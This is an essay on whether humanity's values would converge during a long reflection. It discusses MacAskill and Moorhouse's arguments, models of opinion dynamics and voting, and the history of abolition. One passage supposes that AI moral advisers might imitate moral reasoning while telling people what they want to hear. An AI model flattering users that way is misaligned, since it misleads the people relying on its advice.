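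Moorhouse and MacAskill find such views implausible. A future with a million galaxies of good things exactly balanced by a million galaxies of bad ones would be no better than extinction, yet on these views, adding one common-sense utopia around a single star would turn it into a mostly-great future. OscarD, a commenter under the forum summary, suggested a version that avoids this problem by multiplying people's average welfare by a function of population size that gradually levels off. MacAskill agreed that this works, but replied that the view would still have other faults and would probably imply that early extinction is good, a common problem for views on which value has an upper limit and disvalue doesn't.

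Linear views have strange consequences too. They rank a 0.001 per cent chance of a near-best future, with extinction otherwise, above a guaranteed common-sense utopia, and Moorhouse and MacAskill concede that this can seem fanatical. Their framework also covers only views that can give every future a numerical value, and most people today probably don't have such a view, according to a footnote to the Forethought essay. The claim that there is no easy eutopia is therefore a serious possibility, but it isn't established, and the argument against convergence relies on it repeatedly.

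### Why present agreement may not last

People with very different outlooks already agree that health, wealth and freedom are good. In the Forethought essay, MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that much of this agreement exists because these things are useful for almost any purpose. Someone who thinks only pleasure matters and someone who thinks only satisfied preferences matter will both want hospitals, although neither values health for its own sake.

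With enough technology, people could directly produce whatever they ultimately value. A life designed for maximum pleasure might become unchanging bliss with hardly any preferences, while a life designed to satisfy preferences might be much less pleasant. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine people who value pleasure and people who value satisfied preferences each writing a ranked list of improvements. Both lists start with curing diseases and ending extreme poverty, but the later items differ, and the best future on one list rules out the best future on the other.

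Some present agreement also comes from pressure to conform. The Mormon Church approved of polygamy until 1890, when its president announced a revelation against it after heavy pressure from the US government. Most Mormons now disapprove of polygamy. This fits Mackie's view that people's moral beliefs follow from their way of life, since the way of life changed first and the belief changed afterwards.

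People may also agree because nobody has yet thought for very long. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare moral reflection to a random walk. Two people who start together and walk ten metres are still close, but after a hundred miles they may be far apart. In the simplest version, the expected distance between them grows with the square root of time.

The comparison to a random walk assumes that nothing pulls people's moral views together, which is the point in dispute. With steps of length 1, a typical random walker is about 100 units from the start after 10,000 steps. If something also pulled the walker back by a tenth of the distance to the start at every step, the walker would typically stay within about 2.3 units, however long the walk. People's views will drift apart without limit only if neither moral truth nor human nature pulls them back together.

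### If moral realism is true

Moral truth could pull people toward agreement, and MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that convergence is more likely if moral realism is true. But a truth that doesn't depend on what people want may be very different from what they want, and MacAskill and Moorhouse expect most people would find it weird and even alien. Whether people would still follow it depends partly on how moral beliefs are connected to motivation.

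Internalists think moral beliefs necessarily motivate people. If you believe stealing is wrong, you are at least somewhat less inclined to steal. If they are right, people who learned the moral truth would feel some motivation to act on it, but those who expect this may prefer not to learn it. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest this may be why people don't like lectures about their duty to give to charity.

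Externalists deny that moral beliefs necessarily motivate people. On their view, someone can sincerely believe that stealing is wrong and be no less willing to steal. If they are right, all of humanity could discover the moral truth and carry on as before, much as many people now believe they should give more to charity but don't.

The externalist possibility is more worrying than deliberate ignorance, which is hard for a whole society to maintain. People can avoid a conclusion on purpose only if they already suspect what it is, and over thousands of years somebody will probably work it out and tell everyone else, including children who have no old habits to defend. According to a footnote in the Forethought essay, on strong forms of realism, reflection itself might give people a desire to do whatever is good, even if they lacked it at the start.

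*Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) summarised the argument for forum readers, and OscarD again replied. He thought that most people will do the minimum that polite society requires, but that a few who care about moral truth could slowly influence the rest. Moorhouse answered that this works only if better moral views are also more persuasive, and that bad ideas may spread more easily even among people who reason very well. OscarD replied that true views don't have to be more persuasive, because if ideas otherwise spread at random, a few truth-seekers would still move opinion towards the truth.

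MacAskill and Moorhouse also give little support for the claim that the truth would be alien. Most realists treat considered judgements about particular cases as evidence. If those judgements are fairly reliable, the truth can't be completely alien to the people who make them. If they are unreliable, it is unclear how thinking about them for longer would lead to the truth. *Thoughts on William MacAskill's Better Futures* similarly objects that the essay assumes without argument that people would reach correct moral views through reflection. If people instead perceive right and wrong through a kind of moral sense, ten thousand years of debate might add little.

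### If moral realism is false

If no moral truths exist independently of people's attitudes, what is good depends on people's own idealised attitudes, so it is much less likely to seem alien to them. But nothing outside those attitudes leads different people to agree, unless there is an objectively correct way to idealise attitudes, which anti-realists have little reason to believe.

MacAskill and Moorhouse illustrate the difficulty of reaching agreement with the example of two classical utilitarians, who both want the greatest possible total of pleasure minus pain. The two already agree on more than most philosophers do, but they still have to decide what pleasure is, which brains or computers produce it most efficiently, and which experiences are best. Possible experiences vary enormously, and nobody has had most of them. One utilitarian might fill the galaxies with something like serene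 love, and the other with something like the thrill of discovery. If each thinks the best experiences are far better than the rest, each will regard the other's galaxies as mostly wasted.

Measuring pleasure doesn't settle how good an experience is, because different pleasures may have little in common. Parfit noted in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) that the pleasures of quenching a strong thirst, listening to music, reading a tragedy and knowing that your child is happy don't share any distinctive quality. The Forethought essay considers another measure, how strongly an experience attracts the person who has it. Measuring attraction doesn't settle the question either, because people value hard exercise and sad films, and an experience could be irresistible without seeming worthwhile even to the person having it.

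Classical utilitarianism also assumes answers to many questions that other people would dispute. People would have to agree on what makes a life go well, whether anything besides welfare matters, and how much of one good to give up for another. If two people had a 90 per cent chance of agreeing on each of 50 independent questions, their chance of agreeing on all 50 would be about half of one per cent. Moral questions aren't independent, since one theory may answer many of them, so complete agreement is more likely than this figure suggests. But if every question matters, people who agree on almost all of them can still want very different futures.

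Some readers told MacAskill and Moorhouse that, after reflecting, they would expect to want other people to get what those people want. If everyone came to feel this way, their values would have converged in a way. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare these readers to a six-year-old who is sure that he and a classmate will be best friends forever, because long reflection may leave people with little in common with one another or with their former selves. That is a reason for caution, but people can respect the wishes of others who are not at all like them, so this kind of convergence doesn't depend entirely on people staying similar.

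### Better advice and greater wealth

AI systems far more capable than any human might help people agree. Nick Bostrom, in *Superintelligence* (2014), speculates that the human brain may be so badly suited to philosophy that even the greatest philosophers barely manage it. AI advisers without this handicap could correct factual mistakes and faulty reasoning. They could also let each person run billions of simulated reflections, every one equivalent to millions of years of thought. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect AI eventually to reason about ethics better than any human can.

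Good advice still has to start from someone's values, and people will choose their advisers. Politicians today choose advisers who broadly share their outlook, and ask how to achieve their aims rather than whether to change them. Even a willing listener may not be able to follow an argument that took a superior mind a million years to develop. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare this to explaining online privacy to a Sumerian priest in 2500 BCE.

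In the *Better Futures Discussion Thread*, Moorhouse sees no strong reason why AI couldn't reason about morality as people do. But developers find it much easier to train a skill when they can check against plenty of uncontroversial right answers, and ethics has few. An AI might therefore learn to imitate moral reasoning while telling people what they want to hear. If everyone used the same AI adviser, they might come to agree, but their agreement would reflect how its developers had trained it.

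Wealth might help in a different way, because people may satisfy their selfish wants before their altruistic ones. Suppose that someone's satisfaction is 10 × ln(*x*) + *y*, where *x* is what she spends on herself and *y* is what she spends on others. One more unit adds about 10/*x* if spent on herself and always adds 1 if spent on others. She therefore keeps the first 10 units and gives away the rest, which is half of an income of 20 and 99.999 per cent of an income of a million. In a very rich society, people with even a weak preference for doing good would thus give away most of their resources.

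But some selfish desires may never be satisfied. Someone might want 2,000 years of bliss twice as much as 1,000, want to collect as many galaxies as possible, or want bigger monuments than her rivals have. If spending an extra unit of resources on herself is always worth more to her than giving it away, she will never give anything away, however rich she becomes.

Today's billionaires provide some weak evidence. MacAskill and Moorhouse put their total wealth at about $16 trillion, which would earn $800 billion a year at a 5 per cent real return. They estimate that billionaires give away about $50 billion a year, or roughly 6 per cent of that income. The giving figure is rough. People with more than $30 million gave an estimated $190 billion in 2022, and billionaires hold about a quarter of that group's wealth, so they would have given $40–50 billion if they gave the same share of their wealth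 as the rest of the group.

The 6 per cent figure may understate billionaires' generosity, because they probably reinvest most of their income and may give some of it away later. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate in a footnote that giving may be 20 to 50 per cent of what billionaires spend. The evidence still suggests that great wealth alone doesn't make people devote most of their resources to others. And people who do become more altruistic may support the wrong causes, so the argument from abundance gives more reason to expect altruistic motivation than accurate moral views.

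Altruists might also prevail gradually, because people who want to help future generations tend to save more and so come to own more. But selfish or badly mistaken people can also be patient and save. The process would also be slow, so if people make the most important decisions early, altruists won't have had time to build up much more wealth than others.

### Shared human psychology and the three scenarios

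MacAskill reports that a surprising number of people, including some anti-realists, expect human values to converge so strongly that even a single ruler would have a good chance of bringing about a near-best future. They may be thinking of how much humans share. Nearly everyone dislikes pain, loves some other people and resents unfair treatment, and people who think carefully about ethics often find each other's arguments persuasive. Perhaps people's values would converge because their minds work alike, even if there is no moral truth to guide them.

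MacAskill and Moorhouse consider the objection from shared psychology, but they think shared preferences are too weak to produce convergence. They compare expecting it to expecting two people to pick the same needle out of an astronomically large haystack. This reply is persuasive for the two utilitarians, because evolution gave humans similar reactions to injury and betrayal, but there was no selection for similar opinions about experiences that nobody has ever had. It is less persuasive if value has a low bound, because then people need to agree only where they are most alike. Whether the objection succeeds therefore depends largely on whether eutopia is a narrow target.

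The essay distinguishes three scenarios for what would happen under good conditions:

1. Beings with different preferences hardly ever converge on the right values and act on them.
2. Humans generally converge with one another, but aliens and AI systems generally don't converge with them.
3. A fairly large share of humans, aliens and AI systems all converge.

Many people believe the second, but MacAskill and Moorhouse think the other two are more likely. If human nature is too weak to make humans agree, any agreement would have to come from something about the world, which would probably affect other minds too. One possibility is that the arguments for the correct view are much stronger than those for any other. Another is that people experience goodness directly, as they seem to experience the badness of pain, so that anyone who had a good experience would tend to believe it was good. MacAskill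 and Moorhouse see some merit in this last idea but have little confidence in it.

They also argue that people should mostly act as if the third scenario is true, even if they are unsure. Suppose that nobody converges, that you hold one billionth of all power, and that you expect the future to be worth one hundred-millionth of what it would be worth if you controlled everything. If you devoted your life to gaining power and increased your share a hundredfold, you would raise that to one millionth. Now suppose instead that there is broad convergence, and that a future in which humanity survives is worth 10 per cent of the best. You could then add just as much value by raising the chance of survival by one in 100,000, and MacAskill and Moorhouse think that a dedicated person can do better than that. They note that the argument fails for anyone who is already extremely powerful. The argument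 is also about where effort does the most good, and is not evidence that broad convergence is likely.

Carl Shulman, another commenter on MacAskill and finm's forum summary, reached a similar conclusion. He argued that if the value of the future is the product of very many fragile factors, even a tenfold improvement may only raise it from one ten-billionth of the best to one billionth. It would be far better to prevent a disaster, such as a permanent dictatorship, in a world where people would otherwise converge. MacAskill replied that this is right if there are a hundred factors, but perhaps not if there are five. He added that the argument works when success is easy because people converge. When success is easy because value has a low upper limit, one can't assume that the best outcome on the bounded view is worth as much as the best outcome on an unbounded one.

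A reader in the *Better Futures Discussion Thread* accepted that a near-best future is a narrow target but questioned whether people should aim for it. MacAskill and Moorhouse often compare such a future to a remote island, and the reader pointed out that, by their own analysis, humanity will probably miss it. The reader proposed working on the ship instead, so that society reliably improves wherever it ends up. Moorhouse accepted part of this reasoning in a reply to someone else, acknowledging that even a future with only one hundred-thousandth of the best possible value could contain far more joy, freedom and discovery than all of history so far. So a consensus can fall far short of what an ideal theorist would choose and still be wonderful for the people who live under it.

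## Mathematical models of how groups reach agreement

Every argument for or against convergence assumes something about how opinions change when people think, talk and vote. Mathematical models make these assumptions explicit, so anyone can work out what follows from them. The models show that a group can reach agreement without reaching the truth, even when everyone is honest and patient, though they can't predict what people will value in ten thousand years.

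### Reflection as a random walk

The Forethought essay compares moral reflection to a random walk, which is easiest to calculate if all views lie on a line. Suppose, for example, that two people start at 0 and each flips a coin at every step to decide whether to move one unit left or right. Each step adds 2 to the average squared distance between them, 1 for each person. After *n* steps, the typical distance (the root mean square) is therefore √(2*n*), or about 4.5 after 10 steps and about 45 after 1,000.

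Now suppose that at every step both people also move a tenth of the way back towards 0. This reduces the gap between them to 90 per cent of its size, and its square to 81 per cent, before the coin flips add 2 to the square. The gap *g* stops growing when 0.81*g*² + 2 = *g*², which gives a gap of about 3.2. Even a pull of 1 per cent holds the gap at about 10, so over a very long reflection, whether there is a pull matters much more than how strong it is.

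MacAskill and Moorhouse expect technology to make the steps longer. Some people may stay as they are while others enhance their bodies or upload their minds and redesign them, and they may all rely on AI advisers with different training and personalities. If every step were three times as long, the gap with a 10 per cent pull would level off near 9.7 instead of 3.2. People would end up further apart, but they still wouldn't drift apart for ever. (Even 3.2 may be too far if only a narrow range of futures is any good.)

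The arithmetic is the same whether the point at 0 is the moral truth, a quirk of human psychology or the opinion of a popular AI adviser. There might also be more than one such point. If some people feel a pull towards 0 and others towards 20, they will form two clusters about 20 apart, and someone who looked at only one cluster would think humanity had converged.

### Averaging one another's opinions

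In the statistician Morris DeGroot's (1974) model, people change their opinions only by listening to one another, whereas the two walkers ignore each other. Each person gives a fixed weight to every member's opinion, including their own, and the weights add up to 1. In every round, each person replaces their opinion with the weighted average.

Suppose, for illustration, that two blocs disagree about what share of the reachable galaxies to leave untouched. Bloc A starts at 0 (none) and bloc B at 1 (all). A gives B's opinion a weight of 0.1, and B gives A's opinion a weight of 0.3:

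- new A = 0.9 × A + 0.1 × B
- new B = 0.3 × A + 0.7 × B

After one round the blocs are at 0.1 and 0.7, and after two rounds at 0.16 and 0.52. The gap shrinks by 40 per cent each round, and both blocs converge on 0.25. This is closer to A's starting point because B gives A's view three times as much weight as A gives B's. If they swapped weights, they would converge just as fast, but on 0.75. In both cases the blocs are certain to agree without learning anything about galaxies.

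A bloc can also pull the final agreement toward its own view by listening less. If B cut the weight it gives A from 0.3 to 0.15, they would agree at 0.4 instead of 0.25. If A gave B no weight, both would end at 0, as long as B kept listening. Stubborn people therefore have more influence than open-minded ones, whatever the merits of their views. If neither bloc listens, they never agree. They also never agree if each fully adopts the other's opinion in every round, because they keep swapping opinions. Jackson and Golub (2007) work out which networks of trust lead to a shared belief, and how influence shifts when people redistribute their trust, in *Naïve Learning in Social Networks*.

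Under the right conditions, a group can reach the truth by averaging its members' opinions. *Naïve Learning in Social Networks and the Wisdom of Crowds* models a society in which everyone starts with an independent, noisy estimate of some true quantity. It proves that all opinions converge to the truth as the society grows if and only if the influence of the most influential member shrinks to zero. Suppose that each person's first estimate is typically off by 10. If a million people have equal influence, their final consensus will typically be off by only 0.01. If one of them has a fifth of all the influence, her error alone will typically move the consensus by 2, however many others join. A prominent group can have the same effect.

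They also found that how quickly people approach a consensus is unrelated to whether they converge to the truth. In the example of the two blocs, exchanging the weights changed the consensus they reached but not how fast they reached it. Rapid agreement in the first century of a long reflection would therefore not show that it was going well.

The optimistic part of this result depends on people's errors being independent. If a million people grew up with the same mistaken belief, the average of their beliefs would be mistaken too.

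### Majority votes and shared mistakes

The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, published the best-known argument for the wisdom of crowds in 1785. It assumes that a yes-or-no question has a correct answer and that each voter independently has the same chance *p* of getting it right. By his jury theorem, if *p* is more than one half, a majority is more likely to be right than any single voter, and its chance of being right approaches certainty as the group grows. With three voters, the chance of a correct majority is *p*³ + 3*p*²(1 − *p*), so if each voter is right 60 per cent of the time, the majority is right about 65 per cent of the time.

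In a large group, the majority can be very likely to be right even if each voter is only slightly better than chance. If 1,001 voters are each right 51 per cent of the time, their majority is right about 74 per cent of the time, and with 10,001 such voters the figure is about 98 per cent. If each voter is right only 49 per cent of the time, those figures fall to about 26 and 2 per cent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* notes that when voters are worse than chance, a majority's probability of being correct falls towards zero as the group grows. A vote among ten billion people would thus be almost certainly right or almost certainly wrong, depending on whether each voter was right more or less than half the time.

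In *Jury Theorems*, Dietrich and Spiekermann think that people are unlikely to keep doing worse than chance, because someone who finds out that she is usually wrong can reverse her judgements. A weather forecaster can find this out because she sees the next day whether it rained, but the method helps much less in ethics, where people have no agreed answers to check their judgements against.

Independence is an even less realistic assumption. Secret ballots don't guarantee it, because people who never speak to each other still share evidence, concepts and methods, which can mislead many voters at once. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) describes a theorem that allows for this. Under this theorem, larger groups are still more reliable than smaller ones, but a very large group is right only as often as its shared circumstances favour the truth (plus half of the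 cases in which they favour neither side).

Suppose that shared influences help voters on 80 per cent of moral questions and mislead them on the other 20 per cent. Each voter is right 60 per cent of the time on the first group of questions and 40 per cent on the second, which makes 56 per cent overall. Someone who wrongly assumed that the voters judged independently would calculate that the majority of a group of 1,001 is right more than 99.9 per cent of the time. The true figure is about 80 per cent. Adding voters wouldn't raise it, and would make the majority even more likely to be wrong on the misleading questions.

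If we consider only cases with exactly the same shared influences, the voters' remaining errors might well be independent. But Condorcet's version would then require voters to do better than chance under *every* set of shared influences, including the misleading ones. Dietrich and Spiekermann call this a tension between independence and competence, and conclude that the two assumptions are almost never plausible together. Street's argument about evolution raises the same worry for values. If natural selection gave everyone the same bias on some moral question, asking more people would not remove it.

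Deference to an admired thinker can also make a group less reliable. Suppose each voter would be right with probability *p* alone, but may instead copy an opinion leader, who is also right with probability *p*. The majority of a very large group is still almost certain to be right only if the chance of copying is below 1 − 1/(2*p*), which is just under 2 per cent for *p* = 0.51. Above that limit, the majority is right only when the leader is, which is 51 per cent of the time.

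Discussion makes people's judgements less independent, but Dietrich and Spiekermann argue that on the more realistic theorem it still helps, because people who exchange information become more competent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats deliberation as the sharing of sources, so a diverse group has more to gain from it. After thousands of years, however, people might have shared everything they had. A vote could then still correct individual mistakes, but not errors caused by misleading evidence or ideas that everyone shared.

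Jury theorems may also fail when one option is much more specific than the other. Suppose people vote yes or no on whether one precisely described future is the best, where "no" means that some other future is. Any such precise claim seems unlikely, so most people would probably vote no even when the right answer was yes. The philosopher David Estlund raised this objection, and Dietrich and Spiekermann reply that it applies only when the options differ this much in specificity. Their reply may hold for ordinary politics, but if there is no easy eutopia, people looking for a near-best future face this kind of choice.

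The theorem also assumes a correct answer that doesn't depend on the vote. Moral realists can accept this, but for a proceduralist there may be no such answer. On a subjectivist view, voters who ask what their own idealised selves would want may be answering different questions. Even when there is one right answer, people may not be voting on it. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that voters may be signalling loyalty to their group. They also note that a procedure that gives everyone what they want can lead to a very different outcome from one that pools everyone's best guesses about what is right.

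### Reading the same evidence differently

Voters in a jury model judge only once. Suppose instead that people gather evidence forever, share all of it and update their beliefs perfectly by Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising probabilities. The statistician Leonard Savage argued in 1954 that if the evidence is informative, anyone who gives the truth some initial probability will eventually learn it. Two such people who see the same evidence should then eventually agree, however far apart they start.

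Acemoglu, Chernozhukov and Yildiz (2016), in *Fragility of asymptotic agreement under Bayesian learning*, show that this depends on people knowing how the evidence bears on the question. Suppose they are unsure, and that neither of them completely rules out any long-run pattern of evidence under either answer. They will both learn the pattern exactly, but each will think that it could have arisen whichever answer was true. Their final beliefs are then

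final odds of A = initial odds of A × (likelihood of the pattern if A is true ÷ its likelihood if B is true)

If their initial odds differ, or if they judge the likelihoods differently, they will disagree for ever, except by coincidence.

Such disagreement need not be tiny, even if each person is nearly certain of learning the truth. For example, suppose Ines and Omar want to know whether A or B is true, and watch an endless series of signals, each favouring one or the other. Ines initially gives A a probability of one third, and Omar gives it two thirds. Ines is almost sure that the signals are right very close to 70 per cent of the time, and Omar is almost sure that the figure is very close to 72 per cent. Each also has a tiny suspicion that the signals are worthless.

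Before they see any signals, Ines and Omar are each almost certain that they will learn the truth and that the other won't. If 70 per cent of the signals favour A, Ines becomes almost certain that A is true. Omar expected either 72 or 28 per cent, and in an endless series of signals 70 per cent is too far from both, so he decides that the signals are worthless and keeps his probability for A at two thirds. If the figure is 72 per cent, Omar becomes almost certain of A and Ines stays at one third. If it is 60 per cent, both dismiss the signals and keep their original opinions. In every case, their probabilities for A end up at least a third apart.

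Stronger evidence for A can leave someone less convinced of A. Acemoglu and colleagues give the example of a university president who must decide on a promotion in a field she doesn't know. A colleague tells her that a certain journal publishes only exceptional work. Three papers in it would impress her, and five would impress her more. But if the candidate had 2,000, she would start to doubt what she had heard about the journal. Similarly, someone who finds that all her moral intuitions support her favourite theory might begin to suspect that the theory had shaped her intuitions.

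Many moral disputes look like the one between Ines and Omar. A totalist and a critic of totalism may agree about which thought experiments people find repugnant, and may even be able to predict everyone's reactions to the next one, but disagree about whether the repugnance is evidence against totalism or comes from a failure to imagine very large numbers. More thought experiments of the same kind wouldn't settle their disagreement.

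People may also agree for a long time before they start to disagree. When they have seen only a little evidence, they use it coarsely, so small differences in how they interpret it hardly matter. Their beliefs may converge and stay close until there is so much evidence that these differences begin to matter. Someone who ended a long reflection during such a period would record a consensus that further reflection would have undone.

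But lasting disagreement isn't inevitable. Acemoglu and colleagues prove that for every standard model, some kind of tiny uncertainty prevents agreement, but many other kinds are harmless. In one family of cases, people still reach agreement if the probability they give to surprising patterns falls off very quickly, as in a normal distribution, but not if it falls off slowly. Nobody knows which case better describes moral reflection, or whether moral intuitions resemble a series of independent signals.

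### The order of the votes

People who still disagree after all this may vote on what to do. Condorcet also discovered that when there are more than two options, one majority can prefer A to B, another B to C, and another C to A. Suppose three equally large blocs must choose among three futures. Wild leaves most planets untouched, Bliss fills them with pure pleasure, and Cities fills them with as many ordinary human lives as possible.

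- First bloc: Wild, then Bliss, then Cities
- Second bloc: Bliss, then Cities, then Wild
- Third bloc: Cities, then Wild, then Bliss

Two thirds of the voters prefer Wild to Bliss, two thirds prefer Bliss to Cities, and two thirds prefer Cities to Wild. Each bloc has a perfectly consistent ranking, but the majority doesn't. If people vote on two futures first and then put the winner against the third, the result depends entirely on the order:

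| First vote | The winner then faces | Winner if people vote sincerely | Winner if people plan ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wild or Bliss | Cities | Cities | Bliss |
| Bliss or Cities | Wild | Wild | Cities |
| Cities or Wild | Bliss | Bliss | Wild |

People who vote sincerely pick whichever future they like better in each pair, so the one that enters last always wins. Planning ahead changes the winner, but the winner still depends on the order in which the futures enter. In the first row, for example, the first bloc votes for Bliss over its favourite, Wild, because Wild would then lose to Cities.

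The political scientist Richard McKelvey proved that this problem is very general. *Intransitivities in multidimensional voting models and some implications for agenda control* (McKelvey 1976) covers options that vary along several dimensions at once, such as how much wilderness to keep and how many people to create. *General Conditions for Global Intransitivities in Formal Voting Models* (McKelvey 1979) requires only weak assumptions, chiefly that no two people have locally identical preferences. In general, a chain of majority votes leads from almost any option to almost any other. Someone who controls the agenda can therefore get nearly any result, even one that everybody thinks is worse than some alternative.

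The three blocs can also reach such a result if there is a fourth future, Dimmed Bliss, which is the same as Bliss but slightly less pleasant, and which every bloc ranks just below Bliss. One majority votes to move from Bliss to Wild, another from Wild to Cities, and a third from Cities to Dimmed Bliss. After three fair votes, everyone is worse off by their own standards than if they had never voted.

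In practice, agenda-setters probably have less power than this. Feld, Grofman and Miller show in *Limits on Agenda Control* that it is much easier to move a vote towards the centre of the voters' preferences than away from it, so plausible agendas will probably end near the centre. That makes the outcome more predictable, but a position can be central only because many people are mistaken in the same direction.

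Changing the voting rule doesn't remove the difficulty. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved that, with three or more options, no method of combining people's rankings satisfies five conditions that all seem reasonable. For example, the Borda count, which gives each option points for its place in every ranking, never produces a cycle. With 2 points for first place and 1 for second, Wild, Bliss and Cities tie at 3. But if Dimmed Bliss is added and the places are worth 3, 2, 1 and 0 points, Bliss wins with 6, against 5 for Wild and 4 for Cities. Whoever writes the list can therefore decide the winner by adding an option that nobody would choose.

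Requiring unanimity would prevent the group from moving to Dimmed Bliss through a series of votes. But it would also keep the group in whichever of the other three futures came first, because each is some bloc's favourite and that bloc would refuse to leave it. The result is path dependent under both rules, since it depends on the order of the votes under majority rule and on the starting point under unanimity.

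### What the models leave out

None of these models includes threats or payments, although parties with unequal power will often bargain instead of averaging their opinions. More basically, nobody in them gives reasons. In DeGroot's model, a person who has found a decisive objection moves the others exactly as far as she would by guessing, because only the weight they give her matters. In reality, a junior mathematician who finds a mistake in a famous proof can change all her colleagues' minds in an afternoon, because they can check the step themselves without having to trust her.

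The model in which Ines and Omar learn comes closer, because they can change how they interpret the evidence. But they can only choose between interpretations they had already considered. If they talked, Ines might suggest an explanation for the 70 per cent figure that Omar had never thought of, and he might accept it.

In the voting models, people's rankings and the list of options stay fixed, but discussion can change both. Someone might propose a future that all three blocs prefer to anything on the list. Or the third bloc might hear an argument that moves Bliss above Wild in its ranking. Bliss would then beat both Wild and Cities by two to one, whatever the order of the votes. The blocs would still disagree about which future is best, but they would all rank the options as if these lay on a single line, with Bliss in the middle. The economist Duncan Black showed that majority preferences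 don't cycle when everyone ranks options this way.

Reasons could also pull opinions in a particular direction, which the random walk does not do, though they will pull towards the truth only if sound arguments tend to persuade people more than flattering ones do. Experiments can measure how discussion changes people's opinions, but measuring whether the opinions improve is harder because it requires some way of telling which moral arguments are sound.

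## The historical record of moral change

Nobody has tried a long reflection, but people have changed their moral views many times, and some of these changes have spread around the world. In 1800 slavery was legal in most countries, women could vote almost nowhere, and no country was a democracy by modern standards. Today slavery is illegal everywhere, women vote almost everywhere, and about half of all countries are democracies. If people made these changes because they found out what is right, they might find out much more in ten thousand years. If the changes had other causes, they are a poor guide to where further reflection would lead.

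### Moral progress as discovery

Michael Huemer (2016) treats the historical trend towards liberalism as evidence for moral realism. He uses "liberalism" broadly, to mean recognising people as moral equals, respecting individual dignity and opposing needless violence and coercion. He argues that attitudes to war, torture, slavery, racism, the status of women, dictatorship and empire have all moved in this direction. He doubts that this is a random walk, because the changes fit one coherent outlook, have continued for centuries and have reached nearly every society.

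Huemer then tries to rule out other causes. Genes change too slowly to explain why racial segregation lost its legal backing in the United States in the 1960s. Economics might explain the turn against slavery, but it would be a strange coincidence if unrelated causes had turned people against torture and dictatorship in the same period. He proposes instead that people have some ability to recognise moral truths, though biases from culture and evolution obscure them, and that reformers who overcome these biases gradually persuade everyone else. He compares this with science. The ancient Egyptians and the Iroquois had incompatible stories about how the Earth was made, but astronomers in Egypt and Venezuela now accept the same account.

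The philosophers Allen Buchanan and Russell Powell are optimistic about moral progress if life is safe and institutions work well. In *The Evolution of Moral Progress* (2018), they treat abolition and the growing concern for outsiders as real progress, though they don't rest their case on moral realism. They think evolution gave people a flexible moral psychology, so people become hostile to outsiders where strangers tend to bring disease, raids or competition for food, but can extend their concern much further in better conditions. A long reflection would start in favourable conditions, because the worst dangers would be over. But a leader could undo the progress by persuading people that outsiders threatened them, even if the threat was imaginary.

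Huemer rejects a similar idea, that prosperity brings out liberal values, partly because the aristocrats of the past were rich and secure but far from liberal. However, being rich in a poor society may affect people differently from living in a rich one. The economist Robin Hanson, in *Testing Moral Progress*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, gives the example of fertility, which is much lower in rich societies even when rich and poor people within a society have about the same number of children. He thinks growing wealth explains changes in values better than the discovery of moral truth does. He also doubts that opinions vary less now than thousands of years ago. If he is right, values have changed without converging.

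In *Explaining historical moral convergence*, Hopster (2019) accepts the broad trend but denies that it is a coincidence that needs a realist explanation. The movements against slavery, racism and sexism borrowed one another's arguments and tactics. Governments negotiated the Universal Declaration of Human Rights together in 1948, after living through the same war. Many societies also became similar in wealth and technology, and so faced similar problems.

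Hopster also gives moral reasoning a role in this, mainly as a search for consistency. Someone who condemns dog fighting but eats factory-farmed meat must either find a relevant difference between the two or change her mind about one of them. He admits that consistency doesn't determine which one she will change her mind about, since people can also become consistent by caring about fewer beings. In *Moral Teleology*, the philosopher Hanno Sauer similarly explains moral progress through cultural evolution and argues that realism can't account for such progress.

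These replies weaken Huemer's evidence but don't refute his conclusion. The germ theory of disease also spread through trade, imitation and empire, and it is still true. But doctors could check it by seeing which patients recovered, and nobody has a comparable test for liberalism.

### Why Britain abolished slavery

Abolition is the most studied of these changes. Campaigners in London founded a society against the British slave trade in 1787. Parliament banned the trade in 1807, and in 1833 it passed an act that gradually freed enslaved people in most of the empire. Britain then pressed other countries to follow, and most did over the next century or so. Saudi Arabia abolished slavery only in 1962, and Mauritania in 1980.

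In *Capitalism and Slavery* (1944), the historian Eric Williams argued that Britain gave up slavery because its Caribbean colonies were becoming less profitable and free-market ideas were gaining ground. Wyman-McCarthy (2023), in *Antislavery in What We Owe the Future*, notes that research in the 1970s disproved the claim about profits, but the claim about ideology lasted longer. MacAskill's *What We Owe the Future* lists some of the costs of abolition to Britain. Sugar became about 50 per cent more expensive after emancipation, and the government paid slave owners £20 million, or 40 per cent of the Treasury's annual spending. From 1807 to 1867, Britain spent almost 2 per cent of its national income each year on suppressing other countries' slave trades.

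Economic change may still have made abolition possible without making slavery unprofitable. Nigel Pleasants, cited by Hopster, argues that people had long recognised the moral case against slavery, but the campaign could succeed only once wage labour offered a workable alternative. In the 1980s, the historian Thomas Haskell suggested that markets had changed how people thought about responsibility. In his account, merchants who were used to making long-term contracts and tracing the distant effects of their actions found it harder to see faraway suffering as no concern of theirs. David Eltis, another historian, puts more weight on liberal thought. He argues that once people in north-western Europe believed that everyone had a right not to be coerced, slavery obviously contradicted their beliefs.

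Christopher Leslie Brown, a historian at Columbia University, asks why people who already disliked slavery began to act against it. His book *Moral Capital* (2006) argues that the American Revolution created the necessary conditions for them to act. Each side blamed the other for slavery, which made it a political issue, and the loss of the colonies led the British to ask what their empire was for. In the interview *Making Sense of Moral Change*, Brown adds that nearly all the campaigners had other purposes that mattered to them at least as much as ending slavery. The Quakers, a Christian group that supplied much of the movement's organisation, first withdrew from slaveholding to reinforce their own identity. Thomas Clarkson, whom Brown considers the movement's most important figure in England, was in his early twenties and wanted to make a name for himself.

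Brown thinks that if Britain had kept its American colonies, slaveholders there would have found any interference from London too threatening, and slavery would not have become a political issue in the same way. He also stresses Britain's power after Napoleon's defeat in 1815. In his view, no country abolished slavery independently of British example or force.

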